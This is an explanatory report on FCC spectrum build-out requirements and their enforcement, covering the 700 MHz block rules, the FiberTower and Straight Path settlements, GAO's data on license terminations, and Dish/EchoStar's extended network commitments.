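### What a missed deadline costs

A licensee that misses the first test loses two years of its license term, which also moves its final test from ten years to eight. If it misses the final test, the unserved part of its license ends automatically. The FCC called this rule "keep what you use" and later "keep what you serve". In the example, a company that built only in the city would lose 9,500 square miles but keep the area where 80 percent of the population lives.

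Losing the rights to unserved areas is a mild penalty for a company that never wanted to serve the countryside. It hurts more if the company hoped to build there later or sell those rights. The FCC can also impose heavier sanctions, including fines, for failing either test, and at the final deadline it may cancel the whole license.

Other companies can then apply for the lost area. The original licensee must wait 30 days before applying for whatever remains. A new licensee has to serve its entire area within one year. If it fails, it loses the license and can never again apply for that area on those frequencies.

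The FCC still had to decide how to separate served from unserved land. Its staff first proposed a standard signal strength, but carriers objected that they served customers at weaker signal levels. Under the FCC's *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762, and 777-792 Bands* (2019), each licensee chooses its own method, as long as its map reflects the signal level it has told customers and the agency counts as service. A licensee has a reason to exaggerate its coverage, because it keeps whatever land it can show as served, and comparing its map with its advertising helps detect this only if the advertising is accurate.

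The licensee keeps unserved areas smaller than 50 square miles. A licensee that files no construction report and ignores the FCC's warning loses the entire license, including the areas it serves.

### The small carriers' objections

Several carriers asked the FCC to reconsider the rules in September 2007. It answered on February 28, 2013, fifteen weeks before the first deadline.

The Blooston Rural Carriers, a group of small companies, wanted B-block holders to have the option of a population test. They submitted an analysis of nine markets where they considered the area test impractical. The FCC replied that nine markets out of 734 did not show that the rule was generally unworkable, and that licensees with unusual difficulties could request waivers.

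It also argued that the auction had served as a final check on the area test, because low bids would have led to a re-auction with population tests. Instead, 728 of the 734 licenses drew winning bids, and their total far exceeded the reserve price.

The bidding shows that companies wanted the licenses even with the area test, but it is weak evidence that the test was practical everywhere. The reserve price covered the whole block, so high bids for cities could hide the kind of rural market that worried Blooston. AT&T's neighboring licenses also helped push up the price, and some bidders may have expected the FCC to relax the rule.

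MetroPCS, a mobile carrier, asked the FCC to exclude bodies of water, historic districts and postal areas with fewer than five people per square mile from the build-out requirements. The FCC refused because it wanted coverage in remote places, and it noted that towers on land can serve ships near the shore. It also warned that waiver requests should not rest solely on low population density.

MetroPCS also proposed that a licensee should lose unserved land only when another company made a credible application for it. Otherwise, it argued, the land might go unused after the FCC took it back. The FCC answered that the original licensee could reapply after 30 days if nobody else wanted the land, and that a licensee less likely to lose land would have less reason to build. Both arguments are reasonable, since taking back land that no one else wants does not bring service to it, but a licensee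 may have left the land idle for ten years by the time a rival applies.

Blooston's more basic objection to fines was that a licensee that fails to build is using an option to give up part of its area, not breaking a rule. On this reading, a company could decide at the auction never to serve rural areas and lose only the unserved part of its license area. The FCC rejected this reading because under its rules licensees "shall" provide the coverage.

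Some rural carriers wanted stricter rules. The Rural Telecommunications Group asked the FCC to apply an area test to the C block too, so that the block's buyers would build in rural areas. The FCC declined, mainly because it considered population tests better suited to such large licenses.

### Channel 51 and the missing phones

A different coverage formula would not have solved all of the A-block holders' problems. Television channel 51 uses the frequencies directly below the A block, and to protect its viewers, the FCC banned A-block transmitters within as much as 108 kilometers of a channel 51 station. A circle of that radius covers about 14,000 square miles, more than the license in the example.

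In 2013 there were 33 such stations. Their exclusion zones covered less than 10 percent of the country's land but roughly 40 percent of its population, leaving only about 190 million people outside them. A-block holders could therefore still build on most of the land that counted toward the area test, but they could not reach many of the city customers who would have helped pay for construction.

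The second problem was a shortage of phones. A 4G phone works only on the frequency bands its manufacturer builds in, and an international partnership called 3GPP defines those bands. In November 2007, before the auction, 3GPP members introduced Band 12, which covered the A block, the B block and the neighboring block that the FCC had sold earlier. After the auction, Motorola proposed Band 17, which left out the A block. Motorola said this would protect phones from interference from channel 51 and from the powerful transmitters that the FCC then allowed on the E block.

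AT&T adopted Band 17, which covers two blocks where it was the largest license holder. AT&T's phones could not use an A-block network, and phones made for Band 12 could not roam on AT&T's network. Small carriers struggled to get a choice of affordable phones for Band 12 because no large carrier used it. U.S. Cellular built a Band 12 network, but it told the FCC that no other company had built a comparable one and that Cox had abandoned its plans.

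Four A-block holders petitioned the FCC in September 2009 to require phones that worked across all the blocks, as it had done for the first cellular phones in 1981. The agency opened a rulemaking in 2012 and accepted one of the two interference claims the following year. It found that the E-block transmitters were a real threat, but that channel 51 was unlikely to cause harmful interference on the B block. Interference reached the FCC's limit when a phone received an E-block signal of about −26 dBm, and testers driving near the transmitters found signals stronger than −16 dBm, a level ten times as powerful.

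### The 2013 settlement and the new deadlines

On September 10, 2013, AT&T, Dish and a group of A-block holders told the FCC that they had reached a voluntary solution. Dish accepted much lower power limits on its E-block licenses. AT&T promised that within about two years it would install software to let Band 12 phones roam on its network. After that, half of its new device models for these frequencies would support Band 12 in the first year, three-quarters in the second and all from then on.

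The FCC cut the E-block power limits and moved to make AT&T's promises conditions of AT&T's licenses. A-block holders got much of what they had asked for in 2009, but even if the work stayed on schedule, AT&T would not have to include their band in every new device model until late 2017.

The FCC also gave licensees more time. Its staff had already moved the A block's first deadline from June to December 2013, two weeks before the commissioners rejected the small carriers' petitions. Most B-block holders got the same extension in April. In October, the FCC postponed both again:

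| Block | First test, original date | First test, new date | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 2013 | December 2016, or none for many licenses near channel 51 | June 2019 |
| B | June 2013 | December 2016 | June 2019 |
| C | June 2013 | Unchanged | June 2019 |
| E | June 2013 | March 2017 | March 2021 |

E-block holders, chiefly Dish, could also choose population tests instead of area tests. The FCC canceled the first construction test for an A-block license if the circles around channel 51 stations covered at least 30 percent of the license area's land or more than two-thirds of its population.

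The shortage of phones was a good reason for an extension, since Motorola proposed Band 17 after the auction. Channel 51 was a weaker reason because bidders could see beforehand that it lay next to the A block. If they lowered their bids because of it, they received a discount and later extra time for the same problem. The one new obstacle was that stations on the channel were refusing to negotiate a move because the FCC was planning to buy back television spectrum.

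The B-block extension was broader than these problems required. It covered every B-block holder, including AT&T, which had plenty of Band 17 phones and offered 4G in 63 markets by September 2012. It also passed to anyone who bought a license. RCR Wireless reported that Verizon had been preparing to sell its A and B licenses, so its buyers would benefit too.

The FCC also excused most A and B licensees from a progress report due in 2016. It had introduced these reports partly to find out whether companies were "warehousing" spectrum, but it expected similar information from the construction reports due that December.

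The FCC moved the first test for these two blocks from June 2013 to December 2016 but left the final deadline unchanged, which made the penalty for missing the first test much harsher. A licensee that failed it had six months to reach 70 percent by June 2017, instead of the four years it would have had under the original schedule.

### What licensees lost

Some carriers avoided that penalty through waivers. AT&T's B-block license in a remote part of Alaska required it to cover 35 percent of the land by December 2016. FCC staff granted AT&T a conditional waiver, and the commissioners upheld it over the Rural Wireless Association's objections (FCC, 2018). The association also failed to overturn a waiver that let T-Mobile meet alternative tests for three licenses, according to the FCC's *T-Mobile 700 MHz AFR memorandum opinion and order*.

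Another carrier, the Alaska Wireless Network, held an A-block license covering all of Alaska. The FCC let it meet population tests instead of area tests because of the "unique and unusual challenges" of serving the state, according to NPSTC's *Benchmark Waiver Granted to Alaskan 700 MHz Licensee*. Blooston had wanted this kind of relief as a general right. But the FCC's *700 MHz* page also lists a denied request from the carrier Smith Bagley.

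The first areas returned to the FCC came from licensees that missed the June 2017 deadline. They covered part of the Gulf of Mexico market, parts of two markets in North Dakota, and all of one in northern Texas. The FCC invited applications for these areas from August 12 to September 11, 2019, according to TLP's *WTB Releases Public Notice of Filing Window for 700 MHz Spectrum* (2019). Companies could apply for the remaining areas starting October 25, according to TLP's *WTB Announces 700 MHz Relicensing Window Results and Upcoming Dates* (2019).

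The licensees lost the unserved areas automatically, but no one else could apply for them for more than two years. The FCC had announced the take-back rule in 2007 but did not propose detailed relicensing procedures until August 2017, two months after the construction deadline.

The 2017 deadline applied only to licensees that had missed the first test and had not obtained a waiver. Licensees that passed the first test, and A-block holders excused from it because of channel 51, did not face the final test until June 2019. The four markets therefore cannot be compared with the total number of licenses, 734 in the B block alone, to estimate how many licensees eventually reached 70 percent.

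### Whether Verizon met its C-block tests

Verizon probably met its C-block coverage requirements on the mainland, but no readily available FCC finding confirms it. Its 4G network was running on the block two and a half years before the first deadline, and a national carrier has strong commercial reasons to cover 75 percent of the population. Verizon could also count coverage by companies that leased its spectrum, such as the rural carriers in its LTE in Rural America program.

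The FCC listed nine C-block licenses as Verizon's in June 2019, but that does not show whether Verizon met the construction requirements, because the final deadline fell in the same month and the agency had not yet reviewed the construction reports. Also, a licensee that failed in one economic area would lose only the unserved part of that area, so it could still hold all its licenses.

The Gulf of Mexico has no permanent residents, so when Verizon bought the C-block license there from Small Ventures in 2013, it asked the FCC to measure coverage by offshore platforms instead of people. The FCC agreed and required Verizon to cover 40 percent of the platforms by June 2013 and 75 percent by the end of the license term, according to the FCC's *Small Ventures USA, LP and Cellco Partnership d/b/a Verizon Wireless* (2013). The oil industry's trade association persuaded the agency to include every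 type of platform, not only those used for drilling.

The FCC added a much shorter deadline for the waters farther from shore. It gave Verizon 60 days to file an application to lease that part of the license to a company in Verizon's rural program, as Verizon had promised to do. If Verizon missed the deadline, the offshore license would end automatically.

### The 2026 rules for the upper C-band

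In July 2026, the FCC adopted rules for 160 MHz of spectrum in the upper C-band, between 3.98 and 4.14 GHz. The auction starts on April 27, 2027, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. This band is unrelated to Verizon's C block, despite the similar name.

The FCC requires buyers to cover 45 percent of the people in each license area within two years and 80 percent within six. Both periods start on the date by which satellite operators must leave the frequencies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026), that date is December 30, 2030, for the 75 largest markets and June 30, 2031, for the rest. The six-year deadlines therefore fall at the end of 2036 and in mid-2037.

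| | 700 MHz A and B blocks, 2007 rules | 700 MHz C block | Upper C-band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Land | Population | Population |
| First test | 35 percent in 4 years | 40 percent in 4 years | 45 percent, 2 years after clearing |
| Final test | 70 percent in 10 years | 75 percent in 10 years | 80 percent, 6 years after clearing |
| Missed first test | Final test 2 years earlier | Final test 2 years earlier | Final test 1 year earlier |
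| Missed final test | Automatic loss of unserved land | Automatic loss of unserved parts | Automatic loss of the whole license area |

Starting the construction period after the satellite operators leave avoids part of the A block's problem, because buyers do not lose construction time while someone else occupies the spectrum. Buyers could still face a shortage of compatible equipment, but the FCC also requires mobile devices to work across the whole enlarged C-band from December 31, 2030. A-block holders in the 700 MHz band spent years seeking a similar rule.

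The FCC also narrowed what counts as construction. Buyers of the lower part of the C-band could meet alternative tests with fixed links or networks for connected devices. Buyers of the upper part may still offer those services, but only coverage for the public counts toward the deadlines.

The trade association CTIA had asked for deadlines of two and six years. The FCC adopted them, but its paragraph on penalties still referred to one and five years. It corrected those figures a month later in an erratum, *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026). The leftover figures suggest that an earlier version of the rules had been stricter.

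The choice of a population test partly reflects how far the signals travel. The FCC justified its 2007 area tests by the long reach of 700 MHz signals. Upper C-band signals do not travel as far, so covering 70 percent of the land in a rural market would take many more towers.

Under the 2026 rules, a company that holds the license with one city can pass by covering only the city, which has exactly 80 percent of the population. It can then keep the other 9,500 square miles unused for the rest of its 15-year term, whereas it would have lost them under the area test. If it reaches only 79 percent, it loses the entire license, including the part that serves 790,000 people. Enforcing that penalty would cut off many of the customers the rule is meant to help, so a company that narrowly misses the test would have a strong argument for a waiver.

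## How often the FCC takes back unbuilt licenses

The FCC terminates many licenses whose holders fail to build, but it learns of most failures from the holders. In 2014 GAO counted 3,580 terminations among 26,217 licenses in five wireless services. Two termination cases that ended in 2018 involved spectrum that had become valuable. FiberTower lost 689 licenses and got most of them back. Straight Path kept about 80 percent of its licenses, although the equipment it had reported installing had probably been in place only briefly. The Treasury received about 13 percent of the price AT&T paid for FiberTower and about 20 percent of the price Verizon paid for Straight Path.

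### What GAO counted

GAO chose five of about 45 wireless services. The FCC had auctioned the licenses in three of them: broadband PCS, which carries mobile calls and data; the 220 MHz band, used for paging and two-way radio; and the 39 GHz band, used for fixed links between two points. The FCC grants licenses on application in the other two, fixed microwave and private land mobile radio (which businesses use to dispatch vehicles, for example).

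The auditors used the FCC's licensing database as of September 2013 and looked at construction deadlines through 2012. For the two services without auctions, which have far more licenses, they included only new licenses with deadlines in 2012. They also interviewed ten licensees, nine industry associations and nine spectrum experts.

| Service | Licenses | Met the requirement | Terminated | Sought an extension | Extension requests granted |
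|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband PCS | 3,558 | 88% | 2% | 5% | 42% |
| 220 MHz | 963 | 19% | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| 39 GHz | 1,672 | 50% | 29% | 100% | 83% |
| Fixed microwave | 10,478 | 60% | 21% | Under 1% | 61% |
| Private land mobile radio | 9,546 | 96% | 3% | Under 1% | 96% |
| All five | 26,217 | 75% | 14% | 9% | 74% |

Most of the remaining licenses ended before their deadlines or lost only some of their frequencies. A few were still waiting for the FCC to review a construction report.

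Three-quarters of the licenses in the sample come from the two services without auctions, so the totals mostly reflect licenses that were not auctioned. One company also held 1,955 of the 2,179 terminated microwave licenses. Without that company, the share of licenses that met the requirement rises to 81 percent and the share terminated falls to 7 percent. Among auctioned licenses alone, 67 percent met the requirement, 17 percent were terminated, and holders sought extensions for 38 percent.

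Holders of the larger PCS licenses and of regional 220 MHz licenses had to cover the same shares of the population, one-third within five years and two-thirds within ten, so the strictness of the targets explains little of the difference between the two services. PCS carriers had millions of potential phone customers, while 220 MHz licensees told the FCC that they could not get suitable voice equipment. The FCC gave many of them three more years, but most still lost their licenses.

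The 74 percent approval rate for extensions may overstate the FCC's leniency. FCC officials told GAO that licensees usually check with the staff first and don't file requests they expect to lose. PCS licensees met the requirement on 84 percent of licenses with an approved request and 40 percent of those with a refused one. Extra time probably helped, but the FCC may also have approved the requests of companies that were closer to finishing. Some companies that requested extensions were able to build on time without them.

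The number of terminations also understates how much spectrum came back. In the 39 GHz band, the FCC terminated 489 licenses, and licensees canceled another 308 on or before the deadline.

### Self-certification and automatic termination

A licensee has until 15 days after its construction deadline to notify the FCC that it has met the requirement. If it files nothing, the FCC's licensing software marks the license "termination pending" 30 days after the deadline, and the FCC publishes it in a weekly list. The licensee then has 30 days to show that it built on time. If it does not, the software terminates the license, effective from the original deadline.

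The software accepts, without any review, notifications for licenses that the FCC granted on application. For auctioned licenses, FCC staff read the notification and the accompanying maps and technical documents, and they can ask for more. They do not inspect the site. GAO also found that the FCC had no program for monitoring compliance across a whole service, though the FCC can act on complaints.

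The software therefore catches companies that report nothing. A company that falsely reports construction can keep its license unless the reviewer notices a problem or someone outside complains. GAO relied on the same reports when it counted a requirement as met.

Most of the people GAO interviewed defended self-certification. Licensees know their own networks best, the notifications are public, and the FCC could not inspect nearly two million wireless licenses. Three industry associations, two experts and one licensee wanted more visible enforcement, such as spot checks. These would work especially well against companies with many licenses. If the FCC inspected a random 5 percent of construction reports, a company with one false report would escape inspection 95 percent of the time. A company with 100 false reports would escape with a probability of only

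0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1 percent.

The FCC can take years just to review the reports. In the 220 MHz band, 19 notifications had been waiting at least four years for a decision. The FCC blamed the delay on limited resources and the new legal and technical questions the notifications raised.

### How little construction can be enough

A high rate of compliance may only mean that the requirement was easy. In the 39 GHz band, licensees had to provide "substantial service", and under a safe harbor the FCC would presume they had done so if they built four microwave links per million people. The holder of a license covering 500,000 people could therefore pass with two links.

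GAO did not assess whether the service was useful, and it counted a license for a single radio link the same as one for a large city. It also warned that its results do not apply to other services. Its data end before the first 700 MHz construction deadlines.

All ten licensees in the interviews supported construction requirements, but only one of the nine experts did so without reservation. Three experts said the requirements can reduce auction revenue, as the bidding model predicts. Many of those interviewed considered termination too harsh, partly because a company that has built something loses that investment along with the license. Some preferred a "use it or share it" rule, under which a licensee that misses its target must let others use the idle spectrum.

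### FiberTower: terminated, then restored

FiberTower provided backhaul, carrying traffic between cell towers and larger networks. Through a 2006 merger, it acquired more than 700 licenses in the 24 and 39 GHz bands, covering most of the continental United States. In an order, the FCC (2014) counted 635 licenses at 39 GHz and 102 at 24 GHz.

The company had already received one extension. In 2008, the FCC's Wireless Bureau moved the 39 GHz deadline to June 1, 2012, because it expected mobile broadband to create demand for backhaul. The bureau warned that it did not expect to find substantial service without construction. In 2010, it gave the 24 GHz licenses the same deadline.

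In May 2012, FiberTower asked for more time or a waiver for 699 licenses. Two weeks later it also filed reports arguing that it had provided substantial service, relying heavily on preparatory work such as investing in technology, buying equipment and offering the spectrum for lease. In November, the bureau terminated 689 of the licenses and spared the ten on which it found some construction. It said the company's failure to build was a "business decision" within its control.

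FiberTower blamed a lack of equipment and an undeveloped market. The FCC's commissioners answered that demand for mobile broadband, and so for backhaul, had grown explosively since 2008. *FCC Rejects FiberTower's Effort to Keep Auctioned Licenses* (2013), a post on the law firm blog CommLawBlog, gives the company some support, reporting that nearly all holders of similar licenses had struggled to build and that FiberTower was one of the more successful. But FiberTower also held over 3,000 licenses in lower bands for its backhaul business, which suggests that it had customers and found other frequencies better suited to serving them.

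The case reached the federal appeals court in Washington, where Judge Rogers (2015), in *FiberTower Spectrum Holdings, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, accepted the FCC's view that substantial service requires some construction. But FiberTower had reported building links for 42 of the terminated licenses, including one at a school in Kansas City, Missouri, and neither the bureau nor the commissioners appeared to have noticed. The FCC objected that FiberTower had never listed the 42 licenses in its appeal to the commissioners. Rogers agreed that FiberTower could have listed them, but wrote that the agency could not cancel licenses for lack of construction without reviewing each report.

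The court set aside the termination of those 42 licenses. It also set aside the FCC's refusal to grant an extension or waiver for the others, because the share of licenses a company has built on can affect that decision. The FCC restored the 42 licenses in August 2015 and asked for details of what FiberTower had built. FiberTower replied in October. The FCC had not decided the matter when the two sides settled more than two years later.

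Even the licenses that remained terminated were not available to other companies. FiberTower had filed for bankruptcy in July 2012, and that September a bankruptcy court barred the FCC from reassigning the licenses. The injunction was still in force in January 2018.

By then the spectrum was worth much more, because the FCC had opened these bands to 5G. AT&T had agreed in January 2017 to buy FiberTower, including its claim to the terminated licenses. On January 24, 2018, FiberTower settled with the FCC. It gave up all its 24 GHz licenses and some of its 39 GHz licenses, agreed to end the litigation and promised to pay the Treasury $27 million. In return, the FCC restored the other 39 GHz licenses and moved their construction deadline from June 1, 2012, which FiberTower had missed, to June 1, 2024.

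The FCC's *Order on Remand and Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018) gives four reasons for the waiver. The 24 GHz band would be almost clear for a new auction. FiberTower's surrender of 39 GHz licenses would make it easier to reorganize that band. The payment would address concerns about "undue enrichment", and the settlement would end years of litigation.

AllNet Insights & Analytics, a firm that tracks license ownership, calculated that FiberTower gave up about 240 licenses and kept about 479, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T to lose hundreds of 5G millimeter wave spectrum licenses*. The Competitive Carriers Association, a trade group that opposed the deal, counted only the disputed licenses and said that FiberTower was losing about 100 of 650. The association's president, Steve Berry, called the result a "windfall" for both FiberTower and AT&T.

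The FCC's staff approved the sale that February. Commissioner Clyburn (2018) objected in *Commissioner Clyburn Statement on AT&T/FiberTower Transaction* that Chairman Ajit Pai had refused her request for a full Commission vote. AT&T (2018) put the purchase price at $207 million. The $27 million payment equals 13 percent of that price, or 11.5 percent of the total if AT&T paid it in addition to the purchase price.

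Because of the settlement, GAO's figures probably also include terminations that did not last. GAO counted 345 terminated licenses in the 39 GHz band for which the FCC had granted one extension and refused another. FiberTower had filed exactly 345 extension requests for the same type of license. These are almost certainly the same licenses, and they make up about 70 percent of the terminations GAO found in that band. FiberTower held only 283 other 39 GHz licenses of a different type, so if it kept 479 in all, more than half of the 345 terminations were later undone.

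### Straight Path: a penalty that raised the share price

Straight Path held about 1,000 licenses in the 28 and 39 GHz bands. It had taken them over in 2013 and 2014 from IDT Spectrum and two other companies. Unlike FiberTower, it could cite reports of completed construction. In November 2015, an anonymous report published under the name Sinclair Upton Research alleged that most of the 39 GHz construction reports were fraudulent because nobody had built the systems they described.

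Straight Path hired the law firm Morgan Lewis to investigate. According to the FCC's *Consent Decree* (2017), the firm's interviews and documents indicated that installers had put equipment at the sites, but probably only for a short time. The firm found no sign that any of it remained. These findings contradict the claim that nobody ever built anything, but the links could have served customers only briefly, if at all.

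Under the FCC's rules on discontinued service, a license can end automatically if its holder removes the equipment for 30 days or stops operating for 12 months. Straight Path's licenses did not end this way, because the FCC relied on the company and its predecessors to report what was on the sites. The Enforcement Bureau first questioned Straight Path in September 2016, ten months after the anonymous report. Straight Path replied that its construction reports had satisfied the rules, that the FCC had accepted them, and that the discontinued-service rules did not apply to its 39 GHz licenses.

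In January 2017, the company and the bureau settled on these terms:

- Straight Path gave up 196 of its 39 GHz licenses, about 20 percent of its total.
- It paid a penalty of $15 million in installments.
- It had 12 months to apply to sell all its remaining licenses to unrelated buyers. If it failed, it had to pay another $85 million or give up the unsold licenses.
- It owed the Treasury 20 percent of the proceeds from any sale.

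Straight Path admitted the facts in the decree for civil enforcement purposes, which Verizon had not done in the tethering case. In return, the bureau promised not to pursue Straight Path for leaving the licenses idle while the company looked for a buyer.

Public Knowledge welcomed the settlement as proof of the value of "vigorous enforcement". Straight Path's shares, which had earlier fallen from over $40 to less than $10, rose 31 percent to $41.13 on the day of the announcement, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC fines Straight Path $100 million for failing to deploy wireless service*. They probably rose because the company no longer risked losing everything and now had a clear way to sell. The same day, Pressman (2017) wrote in Fortune's *Bidding War Could Erupt for This Tiny Airwave Holder After FCC Deal* that a bidding war could follow. That May, Verizon outbid AT&T with an offer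 of $3.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Verizon Gets Straight Path as Companies Pay $614 Million Penalty* (2018).

The sale closed on February 28, 2018. In its announcement that day, the FCC (2018) said that Straight Path and Verizon had paid $614.3 million, in addition to the earlier $15 million, and called it the largest civil penalty ever paid to resolve one of its investigations. The payment fits the formula in the decree, which excluded $50 million for the company's other assets:

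$614.3 million ÷ 0.20 + $50 million ≈ $3.12 billion

The two payments total $629.3 million, or about 20 percent of the sale price. A fixed penalty of $100 million would have been about 3 percent.

This case also casts doubt on GAO's count of successes. GAO found that licensees had met the requirement for 839 licenses in the 39 GHz band. It did not name the licensees, but the FCC later wrote that Straight Path had held most of the band's licenses other than FiberTower's. So many of the 839 successes were probably based on construction reports like those the anonymous report challenged.

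### Did failing to build pay?

In August 2017, Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute filed a *Petition to Deny* (2017) asking the FCC to block the Verizon sale. They wanted the FCC to terminate Straight Path's licenses and auction them, so that the public would receive the money and smaller carriers could bid. They argued that letting the company profit from a failure to build would encourage speculators and damage the FCC's credibility. Public Knowledge's earlier praise for the settlement conflicts less with this position than it seems to, because in January the group had described the settlement as returning the licenses to the FCC, and most of them went to Verizon instead.

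The two groups calculated that Straight Path would keep $2.38 billion after penalties. They subtracted the 20 percent share and the full $100 million, but $85 million of the $100 million never came due, so Straight Path actually kept about $2.5 billion.

The case for the settlements is that they moved idle spectrum to companies that had a use for it. In its notice on the Verizon sale, the FCC (2017) recorded the companies' argument that the licenses would help Verizon develop 5G services. AT&T said it would start using FiberTower's spectrum within the year. Settling can also be faster than termination. Straight Path's licenses reached Verizon less than 14 months after the consent decree, while the FCC still could not give most of FiberTower's terminated licenses to anyone else more than five years after termination.

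The critics answered that Verizon had promised neither a launch date for its 5G network nor service to rural or low-income areas. They also worried about competition, estimating that Verizon and AT&T would together hold over half of the available spectrum at 28 GHz and roughly two-thirds at 39 GHz. The FCC's staff refused to suspend the Verizon transfer because the Competitive Carriers Association had not shown that its members would suffer irreparable harm (Fierce Network, *FCC rejects CCA request for stay in Verizon/Straight Path license transfer*). The commissioners later dismissed the association's challenge (FCC, *Application of Verizon Communications Inc. and Straight Path Communications, Inc*, 2018).

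The critics have a good argument on revenue. Suppose the FCC had fought Straight Path in court, won after five years and auctioned the licenses for the same $3.1 billion. Discounted at 7 percent a year, that would have been worth about $2.2 billion at the start, while the FCC received $629 million. Litigation would therefore have had higher expected revenue if the FCC's chance of winning was more than about 28 percent. That chance is hard to judge because Straight Path had real defenses. The calculation also leaves out what the public would have lost while the spectrum sat idle for five more years.

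The settlement terms are also a weak deterrent. Suppose a hypothetical company can resell its licenses for $100 million whether or not it builds, and construction would cost $40 million and earn nothing. If the FCC cancels the licenses of every company it catches, building is cheaper when the chance of being caught is above 40 percent. On Straight Path's terms, the company gives up a fifth of its licenses, sells the rest for $80 million (if the surrendered licenses are of average value) and pays the Treasury $16 million. It keeps $64 million, so not building costs it $36 million, which is less than the cost of construction even if it is certain to be caught.

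FiberTower's owners probably lost much more than the 13 percent suggests, because the termination would have lowered the price AT&T was willing to pay. By the petitioners' figures, Straight Path's licenses totaled about 132 billion MHz-pops, so Verizon paid about 2.3 cents per MHz-pop. The petitioners estimated that AT&T would hold 122 billion after buying FiberTower. Even if the settlement cut that amount in half, AT&T paid only about a third of a cent per MHz-pop. Part of the difference comes from the bidding war for Straight Path, but AT&T had also agreed to buy licenses that might never be restored.

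FiberTower asked for more time and lost its licenses within six months of the deadline. Straight Path's predecessors reported that they had finished building, and the licenses stayed in force until an outsider challenged the reports. A licensee comparing the two cases would have little reason to admit being behind schedule. When the FCC settled with FiberTower, it used Straight Path's terms as a benchmark, writing that the $27 million would put the two companies in "substantially the same position".

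## Dish and EchoStar: a promised fourth network, extended and then sold

Dish Network, a satellite television company, collected spectrum licenses for more than ten years before it ran a mobile network on them. In 2019 it got more time to build in return for promising to create the country's fourth nationwide network. It passed the main coverage tests in 2023 and won another extension in 2024. In 2025, after the FCC threatened to take licenses back, it agreed to sell most of the spectrum for about $42.6 billion. A court has since released Dish from its promise, and in late 2026 many of the companies that helped build the network were still trying to get paid.

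### Six sets of licenses

Dish bought most of its licenses at auction, some through other companies. The names beginning with AWS (Advanced Wireless Services) refer to bands that the FCC opened to mobile networks at different times.

| Licenses | How Dish got them | Original final deadline | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MHz E block | 2008 auction | June 2019, later March 2021 | In neither sale |
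| AWS-4 | Purchase from two bankrupt satellite companies, 2012 | March 2020 | SpaceX |
| AWS H block | 2014 auction | April 2024 | SpaceX |
| AWS-3 | Auction that ended in 2015, through Northstar and SNR | October 2027 | SpaceX (part) |
| 600 MHz | 2017 auction | June 2029 | AT&T |
| 3.45 GHz | Auction that ended in January 2022 | 2030 | AT&T |

The AWS-4 licenses are the exception. Dish acquired them from DBSD and TerreStar as satellite licenses. Later in 2012 the FCC allowed ground-based mobile networks in the band, according to its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the sale to SpaceX. Dish therefore gained the right to run a mobile network there without bidding against the carriers. The build-out requirement came with that right, so it could not have lowered an auction price.

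Dish missed its first construction tests on the E block and AWS-4 in March 2017. The penalty moved its final test up to March 2020, after which Dish stood to lose unserved areas. By the summer of 2019, it had less than a year left and had no mobile network.

### The 2019 bargain

That summer T-Mobile and Sprint, the third- and fourth-largest carriers, wanted to merge. The Justice Department agreed to settle its objections if they sold Sprint's prepaid brand, Boost Mobile, to Dish and Dish built its own network. Public Knowledge (2025) later reminded the FCC that Boost was to be the "new fourth competitor".

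Dish told the FCC in July 2019 that it would become a "nationwide facilities-based competitor", meaning one with its own network. In September 2020 the agency wrote Dish's commitments into its licenses. The main terms were:

- Dish had to offer 5G service to 20 percent of the US population by June 2022 and 70 percent by June 2023.
- By June 2023 it also needed at least 15,000 sites and average download speeds of 35 megabits per second, which it had to prove by drive testing (measuring the signal from a moving vehicle).
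- On the 600 MHz licenses, it had to reach 75 percent of the people in each license area by June 2025.
- It could not sell the 600 MHz licenses for six years without the FCC's approval.
- If it fell short, it could owe the Treasury up to about $2.2 billion and lose licenses.

The bargain postponed the deadlines Dish was about to miss but moved the final 600 MHz deadline four years earlier. The restriction on sales added little, since every sale already needs that approval.

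The $2.2 billion payment was large by the FCC's standards but small next to the cost of the network. Dish Wireless, the subsidiary that built the network, and its affiliates spent more than $13 billion on it from 2020 to 2025, according to bankruptcy filings cited in the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of July 30. A company that risked only the payment would have paid it instead of building the network. Dish had a reason to build because it could also lose its licenses.

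No other company could compete for this extension. The government negotiated it in 2019 with Dish, which already held the idle licenses, because officials needed a buyer for Boost that could plausibly become a carrier. In an auction, a carrier that could have built faster might have outbid Dish.

### A network with few customers

Dish announced in June 2023 that its network reached more than 70 percent of the population. That September, the FCC confirmed that Dish had met most of the targets. Confirming the speed target took longer because it depended on the drive tests. Dish is not known to have paid any of the $2.2 billion.

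Dish did much of what it had promised for 2023 but did not become much of a competitor. Boost had 9.4 million subscribers when Dish took over in 2020 and about 7 million at the end of 2024, or 1.2 percent of the country's mobile connections, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the sale to AT&T. In May 2025 EchoStar, by then Dish's parent company, reported that only 1.3 million of them were on its own network. The rest used the networks of AT&T and T-Mobile, which Dish paid for access. Construction spending came to about $10,000 for each customer on the new network.

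The 2019 targets were for coverage, speed and sites, and a company can meet all three while most of its customers' calls go over another carrier's network. A target for customers or traffic on the new network would have come closer to what the Justice Department wanted, although a carrier has more control over how much it builds than over how many people choose it.

The June 2025 deadlines were harder to meet because they applied license by license. In September 2024 EchoStar asked for more time, and within days the FCC's Wireless Bureau agreed, moving some deadlines to as late as June 2028. In return EchoStar promised to reach 80 percent of the population by the end of 2024, build faster in certain markets and offer a low-cost plan nationwide. VTel, a small carrier in Vermont, petitioned the FCC to reconsider the extension.

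### From inquiry to sale in four months

SpaceX wanted more spectrum for its Starlink satellites to connect directly to ordinary phones. In 2025 it told the FCC that Dish "barely uses" its spectrum to serve mobile customers. FCC chairman Brendan Carr then threatened to revoke licenses and objected to the extension the agency had granted under President Biden, according to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026). In May 2025 the FCC opened two inquiries, one into the build-out and one into EchoStar's use of the AWS-4 band for satellite service.

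EchoStar had large debts, and its licenses were among its most valuable assets. On May 30 it withheld about $326 million in interest, and three days later another $183 million. It announced at the end of June that it would make both payments but skip a third, of $114 million.

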